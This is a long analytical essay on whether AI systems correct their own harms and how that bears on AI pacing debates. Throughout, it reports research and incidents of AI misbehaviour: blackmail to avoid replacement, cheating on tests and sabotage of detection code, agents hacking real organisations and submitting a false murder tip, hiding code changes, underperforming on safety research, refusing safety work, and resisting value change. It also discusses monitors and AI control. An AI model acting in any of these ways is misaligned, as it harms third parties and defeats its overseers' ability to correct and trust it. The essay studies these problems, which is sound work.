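If powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, one possible conclusion is that responsible people should get it first. Alexander defended a version of this view in his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and warn the media and governments.

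Alexander wants to keep open an option he calls Plan C. In this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can over those that don't. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last possible moment before the others catch up. He fears that if the careful people all resign, the careless ones will reach dangerous AI first.

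Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied to Alexander on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, with what he called medium confidence. He drew on Alexander's own essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument. Buterin thinks racing to build the most powerful AI is the first kind, because anyone who believes they are the good guys can use the same reasoning to justify it. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the cruder view that America must dominate AI before its enemies do.

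This is a strong reason to distrust the plan as a general rule, because several groups that each consider themselves the careful one will end up racing each other. But whether quitting would lead to a better result in this case still depends on what the remaining companies would do and whether governments would listen to the people who quit.

Plan C also requires a company's lead to be longer than the safety work, which takes 17 months or more in Gan's scenario. A lead of only a few months is too short, and the lead is likely to shrink as companies race harder. If the plan did work, a handful of people would have sole control of the most capable AI in the world, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues warn about.

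Buterin has more sympathy than Alexander for the laboratories in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, because he doesn't want a small group in one country to decide who gets to use AI. In polls he ran in 2023, respondents greatly preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting anyone monopolise it, though his followers don't represent the general public. But the NCSC attributes the recent rise in cyberattacks partly to cheap, capable open models. Spreading AI widely protects people from a powerful few, but it also arms everyone else, including any future group like Aum Shinrikyo. Buterin proposes building the defences first, which is least convincing in biology, where they are furthest behind.

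Alexander and Buterin could each cite the cryptographic weaknesses in support of their views. Alexander could say it matters a great deal that the companies that found them chose to warn a government instead of exploiting them. Buterin could reply that two companies and the US government knew about a weakness in everyone's security, and nobody else had any say in what they did about it.

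## Whether AI systems correct themselves as they improve

Apart from deliberate misuse by people, AI systems also make mistakes and cause damage that nobody asked for. If intelligence corrects its own harms, more capable systems should cause less of this harm and catch more of it themselves. Both predictions are easier to test in machines than in people, because researchers can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one thing about its training, and repeat the test.

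### Finding their own mistakes

Early results were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without being told whether they had been right. After one review, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models did improve when the researchers used an answer key to decide when revision should stop, but then the models were not detecting their own errors.

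Detection still seems to be the main difficulty. According to research reviewed in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models can often repair an error once somebody shows them where it is, but they can't find it themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier answer. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the ability but weren't using it. One explanation is that training examples seldom show anyone making a mistake and going back to fix it. Models rewarded for reaching the right final answer learn to go back more often.

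A more capable model isn't necessarily better at noticing its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were subtler. The comparison used only a few models, which are now old, and a model that corrects a larger share of its errors can still have more of them left. Suppose a weak model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and corrects 25% of them, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and corrects 15%. The weak model still has 30 wrong answers and the strong one has 8 or 9. The strong model is much more reliable, but a busy reader may be less likely to spot its remaining errors.

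Asking a model what went wrong is also a poor test of whether it will do better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' explanations of their errors with their accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations did not always match the models' behavior.

When an answer can be checked, however, AI can already correct experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found that the human solutions contained subtle errors and Astra was right in every case. Other models were less careful with their own work. GLM 5.3,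 an open-weight model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

Models did worse on office work without a single right answer. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round of the tests, shows how such a bias can spoil research. In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

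Astra was skilled enough to recognize the errors in both the physics and the experiment. But the physicists had an independent solution to compare with Astra's, and they went back to the calculation when the two disagreed. In the Epoch experiment, nothing contradicted Astra until a person read the report.

### What more capable models value

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether a model's values improve as it becomes more capable. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and had models of different sizes choose between them, two at a time. They then looked for a score for each outcome that would together predict a model's choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores exist.

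The larger models' choices were more consistent and fitted the scores better, but the values they implied weren't especially good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as instrumental convergence would predict. These were answers to survey questions, and a model that has to choose will pick something even if it has no settled view, so the exchange rates may be a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do in a real emergency. Still, the study gives no evidence that models become kinder as they become more coherent. The researchers moved a small model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, but only by training it.

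A better way to separate values from ability is to change a model's values while leaving its abilities nearly unchanged. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), with results that partly surprised them. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a programmer asking for help and getting code with hidden security flaws. The examples never mentioned ethics or politics. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

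When the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code, but with the user requesting the code for a computer security class, the hostility didn't appear, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of character that writes bad code for a person who trusts it. It was about as intelligent after the training as before, so its earlier decency can't have come from its intelligence.

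People could undo the change about as easily. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who controls a model and wants it to behave well, but someone who steals a model for fraud can use the same technique to make it behave badly.

Developers can also cause this kind of damage by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks like those the company uses to train Claude. The model then hid its intentions and cooperated with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They largely prevented the cheating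 from leading to other bad behavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, presumably because it then had no reason to see itself as a cheat.

Not all bad behaviour comes from bad values. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

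incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose we ask a model many times for the length of a bridge that is 100 metres long. If the model always answers 110, the bias is 10 and the variance is 0, so the incoherence is 0. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the bias is 0 and the variance is 100, so the incoherence is 1. The average error is 10 metres in both cases.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or even worse. The researchers therefore expect that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves, if bias falls faster than variance.

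Random errors are easier to correct than consistent ones. A hospital that asks an AI the same question nine times and takes the most common answer will remove many of the random errors but none of the consistent ones. This only helps with answers, because an agent's action, such as deleting a database, takes effect on the first attempt.

### What training changed

Hopeful early evidence on behaviour came from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They told models to avoid stereotyped or discriminatory answers and measured whether the models did so. The ability appeared in models with about 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and it typically grew with model size and training on human feedback. Greater capability helped because larger models better understood what bias was,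 but people supplied both the instruction and the training. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models were neither morally sensitive nor able to use outside feedback well.

More recent evidence comes from tests of whether an AI agent would blackmail someone. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of tests, while Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in these tests. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and was not much more capable than Opus 4, so the improvement almost certainly came from training. Anthropic blames the earlier behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil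 and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training improve Claude's behaviour. Training older Claude models on cases very similar to those in a test improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misconduct in fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though those situations were quite different from the ones in training. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

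In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Both views can be right, because teaching a model reasons may generalise better than drilling it, but still not far enough for a model that will work in settings nobody has tested.

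Careless behaviour has become rarer too. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, the share of tests in which a model failed by taking destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Each model was more capable than the one before and also had different safety training, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. Mythos Preview rarely started acting destructively by itself, but when testers wrote an opening that had already put it on a bad path, it still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases.

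### Agents on other people's computers

In several incidents in 2026, agents did things to real organisations that nobody had asked them to do. Most happened while companies or governments were testing the models. The agents usually had a legitimate task and did something illegitimate to complete it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report in August and has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in such tests.

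Four other incidents began with a human mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked, so confusion might be only a partial excuse. The model kept to the exercise and never tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

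Anthropic found the first three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a group of transcripts it should have included. The company found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering records requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic needed AI for a search of that size, but it learned of the gap in the first search only because of an outside request.

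In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some involving US government websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment or a token, used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tools, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic thought the practical effects were minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

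Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form after Anthropic asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The police had flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police were angrier about the delay, since they heard about the incident only two months later.

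*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australia was notified 84 days later, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), which compares the two sides' accounts. OpenAI says its model saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators are still examining. Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

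Something similar happened to Epoch AI in October, while another company was testing the alignment of AI agents. *Our latest work* describes three events in which the agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. These sensible measures correct the models from outside. The incidents were not urgent, because a fake tip and a list of file names do little lasting damage. With the same delays of two to seven months, nobody would have known about an irreversible action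 until long after it was done.

### Having AI do the alignment research

People may not be able to study AI systems as fast as companies improve them. Some developers therefore hope to hand over much of the work to AI. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, though it broke up the team the following year. The idea outlived the team, and works roughly like this:

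1. Developers build an AI about as good at research as a skilled person, and test it as thoroughly as they can.
2. Thousands of copies look for flaws in models, propose better ways to train them and run the experiments.
3. People check the results and use the best methods to train a more capable successor.
4. The successor takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

If it succeeded, it would be the most direct example of the self-correction claim, since the growth of machine intelligence would itself produce the means of controlling that intelligence.

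One of the problems is how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They measured how much of the gap the strong model made up:

gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model would get 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 80% after learning from the weak model's flawed answers, it has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or 67%. When Burns and colleagues used a model of about GPT-2's ability to train GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 performed at around the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model.

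*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic later gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared the results. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the copies recovered 97% within days. But their best method brought no clear benefit when Anthropic tried it in training a full-sized commercial model. Some copies also tried to cheat, for example by running code to find the right answers instead of relying on the weak teacher. The people running the experiment caught this because they had a score to check and knew how an honest result should be reached.

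AI has also begun to find hidden faults. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a secret objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The company later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it could pool the results of many investigations.

Open-ended research is harder for AI systems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on Epoch AI's early tests. Chandra and colleagues were impressed by the agents' calculations but found the agents poor at two skills that alignment research needs a good deal of: changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and judging which problems are interesting.

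### Whether the corrector can be trusted

The plan seems circular. We want AI to do the research because we don't know how to make AI trustworthy, but we need to trust the AI that does it. An untrustworthy AI might approve its own faults or build them into its successor.

An AI needn't be scheming for its faulty research to pass review. Suppose 5% of its studies contain a serious fault and each checker catches 80% of these faults. With three independent checkers, only 5% × 0.2³, or 0.04%, of studies would have a fault that everyone missed. But if the checkers are copies of the AI that did the work, and half of the faults come from a blind spot they all share, at least 2.5% of studies will get through with a fault, however many copies check them. Using different companies' models should help, but perhaps less than we'd hope. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines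 AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

Faults can also pass between models without any reader noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on those numbers alone, and the share of its answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different original models. Hostile traits passed on in the same way, so an AI that produces training data for its successor could pass on a fault without intending to.

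Deliberate interference is also possible. In July, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models hid changes to code, altered records and mislabelled transcripts, sometimes to protect another model or influence an evaluation. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model and says it caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. These findings may not conflict, since a model can be careful with a user's files and still do poor safety research. But it is hard to tell whether a model that does poor work is underperforming deliberately. Researchers who looked for sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 found none, though two of those models often refused to do safety research, for example when it would reduce a model's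 autonomy.

Defenders of the plan reply that we don't have to trust a researcher whose results we can check. A proof is the clearest case, because a computer can verify every step no matter who wrote it or why. People can also check an AI's search for a hidden objective that they planted, since they already know the answer. Even a hard question can become easier to judge if two AIs argue over it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a story that the judges hadn't read and had them argue for opposite answers to a question about it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without one.

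This reply is strong for work with a known answer. But we most want to know whether a model will behave well when it has real power and thinks no one is watching, and we can't state that as a theorem or check it against a known answer. An AI that is excellent at finding faults planted to test it may still miss faults the testers didn't think of.

Another reply is AI control, which means assuming the worst about the AI and limiting what it could get away with. A weaker model that developers have more reason to trust reviews everything the stronger one does and passes the most suspicious parts to people. The weaker model may miss a clever trick, but the stronger one can't reliably predict which tricks will be missed, and one failed attempt could expose it. Independent evaluators add a check that doesn't depend on the company's judgement. For example, METR's request for records led Anthropic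 to find an incident it had overlooked.

Optimists also point out that no one has to leap from today's models to a superintelligence, because each generation needs only to check one slightly more capable than itself. Smaller steps make each check easier, but more checks have to succeed. If each of ten handovers between generations had a 95% chance of preserving good values, and nobody repaired a failure, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. People can improve those odds by stopping to find and fix faults between handovers, if they are willing to wait for the results before training the next model.

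## What this means for how fast to build AI

The optimists' strongest practical argument is that finding and fixing an AI's faults takes time, and a better AI might have saved some of the people who die in the meantime. Andreessen's manifesto, as Fortune quotes it, says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that such an AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If intelligence reliably corrects its own harms, delay causes these deaths without any benefit. If it doesn't, delay could save more lives than it loses, provided it makes AI sufficiently safer.

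### The cost of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year.) Suppose AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to speed. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, or this share of the people now alive:

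60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

The delay breaks even for them if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is also 60 million. The exact figure is a little lower, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people its early arrival was supposed to save. If the chance of extinction is 20%, the delay breaks even at about 0.6 percentage points.

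Alexander's estimates of that chance start at 20%. At 20%, a year's delay is justified if the safety work done in that year removes at least about 3% of the danger. At 1%, the work would have to remove about three-quarters of it, and below 0.7%, no amount of safety work could justify a year's delay on these terms. So two people who agree about the value of life can still disagree about delay because they estimate the chance differently.

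AI is unlikely to end all deaths. The causes Andreessen names include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and if AI prevented only those, the break-even point would be 0.015 points. Other assumptions also move it a long way:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
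|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI ends a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI gives each person it saves 10 more years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI ends all deaths, and 92 billion future people count as much as we do | 0.06 points |
| The same, but AI would also remove another extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.16 points |

The last row matters because people often assume that concern for future generations favours delay. It usually does, but if AI would reduce other dangers, waiting also adds to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk.

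New medicines also need trials, factories and clinics, so they would save lives only gradually. Delay would still do harm, because starting a year later pushes the whole process back by a year.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk people should accept in exchange for getting richer. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% for every year people use it, and every year of use also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have more reason to protect their lives as they get richer, so they should stop using the AI when

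value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a person, so the left side, the ratio of the two, is now about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and people should use AI until the left side rises to 10. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, but they show that the decision to use AI at all can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

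How long people should keep using the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, having run a 33% risk of extinction. If wealth can improve a life only up to a limit, as in many standard economic models, they might stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having run a 4% risk.

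In Jones's other model, AI is a single gamble. With the same kind of ceiling on well-being, people should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. But if the faster growth comes with half the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of a longer life, because each extra year is worth as much as the one before.

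This makes the case for speed depend much more on medicine than on abundance, Andreessen's usual theme. It also leads to some strange conclusions. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate, since all later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, a utilitarian who adds up years of life would accept a 50% chance of ending humanity to double everyone's lifespan. People who find that trade monstrous may think, as Jones says many do, that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although his models treat the two as equal.

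They also treat the risk as fixed, although people can spend money and time to reduce it. Houlden (2024) added safety progress to the model in *The AI Dilemma*, and corrected calculations showed that a pause is best under some assumptions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States) on reducing the danger is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

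### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, who earlier warned that some technologies could destroy the civilization that invents them, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

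He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

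Few people propose never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. The best wait in years is

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk if we launched today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, we should launch at once. It gives these waits:

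| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today is 20% | Risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, it is finished soon, so a long wait is unnecessary.

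The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young and will die late in that period. At the real death rate of about 0.75% a year, the best wait in the 20% column rises from 8 months to about 11 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. As a rough check, about 8% of people now alive would die over ten years, while the risk of extinction would fall from 20% to 7%.

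In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time between building it and releasing it. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after building it, when they can study the real system and use its help. He therefore suggests moving quickly at first and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to the timing of Alexander's Plan C. In a further version, developers test the system repeatedly and release it only when the results are good enough. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

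Häggström, who defended the standard argument for existential risk against Müller and Cannon, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One reason to be uneasy is that life expectancy is an average, so a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% 1,400 years each would raise it from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's later models include some aversion to risk, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable now, and anyone who proposes a long delay should justify it to them.

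### Losing the benefits

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside reply to accelerationists that extinction would forfeit the benefits they want. This is a good answer to anyone who counts only the lives lost to delay. It doesn't settle how long to wait, because Jones and Bostrom already count what extinction would forfeit and still find some risk of it worth taking. The answer therefore depends in large part on how likely extinction is.

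Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that nobody has given good evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. They were answering Yudkowsky and Soares's book, not the *Overview*, and their argument doesn't rely on the harms of delaying AI. They object that the book supports its prediction of alien motives in AI with parables. The book's appendix lists real cases of misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, but Barnett and colleagues think these look like human failings.

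They also reject the comparison with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture.

These are fair criticisms of the claim that AI's goals will almost certainly be alien. They are less reassuring about harm, since the officials at Wannsee had human motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare in AI, as it is in people. But a rare failure in a system far more capable than any person could do much more harm than a common one in a chatbot.

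Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that people will make AI safe as they made cars and aircraft safe, by using each version, noticing what goes wrong and improving the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because a failure would then leave nobody to fix it. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the stages before and after that point. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend some time in a similar position, when people can still correct them.

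The record so far partly supports techno-optimists. Newer Claude models have stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests, and the companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems tightened their safeguards afterwards. But some of those incidents took months to come to light. If a company trains a new model every few months, it may build the next one before it has found the last one's faults. A model could also behave well while it is weak and differently once it has a real chance of achieving its own goals, and experience with weak models would not reveal that. People who rely on learning from each version therefore have a reason to want AI to advance slowly enough for them to learn.

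### Who has to prove what

Neither side can prove its estimate of the risk, so the burden of proof can decide the matter.

Some versions of the precautionary principle are stricter than others. A weak version, which governments agreed to in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version, which a group of scientists and campaigners adopted at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, requires those who want to do something risky to show that it is safe.

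The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative. He argued that the freedom to innovate is extremely valuable, that people should count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents, and that those who want the restriction should have to justify it. Andreessen firmly supports this view. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, he writes that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle instead to German environmental policy in the 1970s, including clean-air laws, though the deaths that followed Germany's reactor closures are a good example of the harm precaution can do.

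Suppose we can't determine from the evidence whether a planned system has a 1% or a 20% chance of causing extinction. The strict precautionary principle forbids its developers to build it, because they can't show that it is safe. The proactionary principle lets them go ahead, because it requires critics to prove the danger and they can't do so.

Nobody can show that building the system is safe, or that waiting a year is safe when 60 million people die in that time, so strict precaution seems to forbid both. The proactionary principle works best when early harm gives critics the evidence they need, as crashes did for aircraft, but if the harm is extinction, that evidence would come too late.

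The burden of proof can depend on how hard a mistake would be to reverse, as with leaded petrol and nuclear power. A hospital needn't prove that an AI that reads X-rays will never make a mistake, but the case for requiring proof in advance is much stronger for a system that will design its own successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders now want laboratories to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems.

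### Pacing AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they don't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signers worry that no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind.

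A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, paused training and later said the company might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". The signatories and Altman both assume that people can correct AI's harms but may need more time than competition allows. In September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws went further, saying in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

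Amodei makes the most detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he wants companies to slow down enough to stay safe. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

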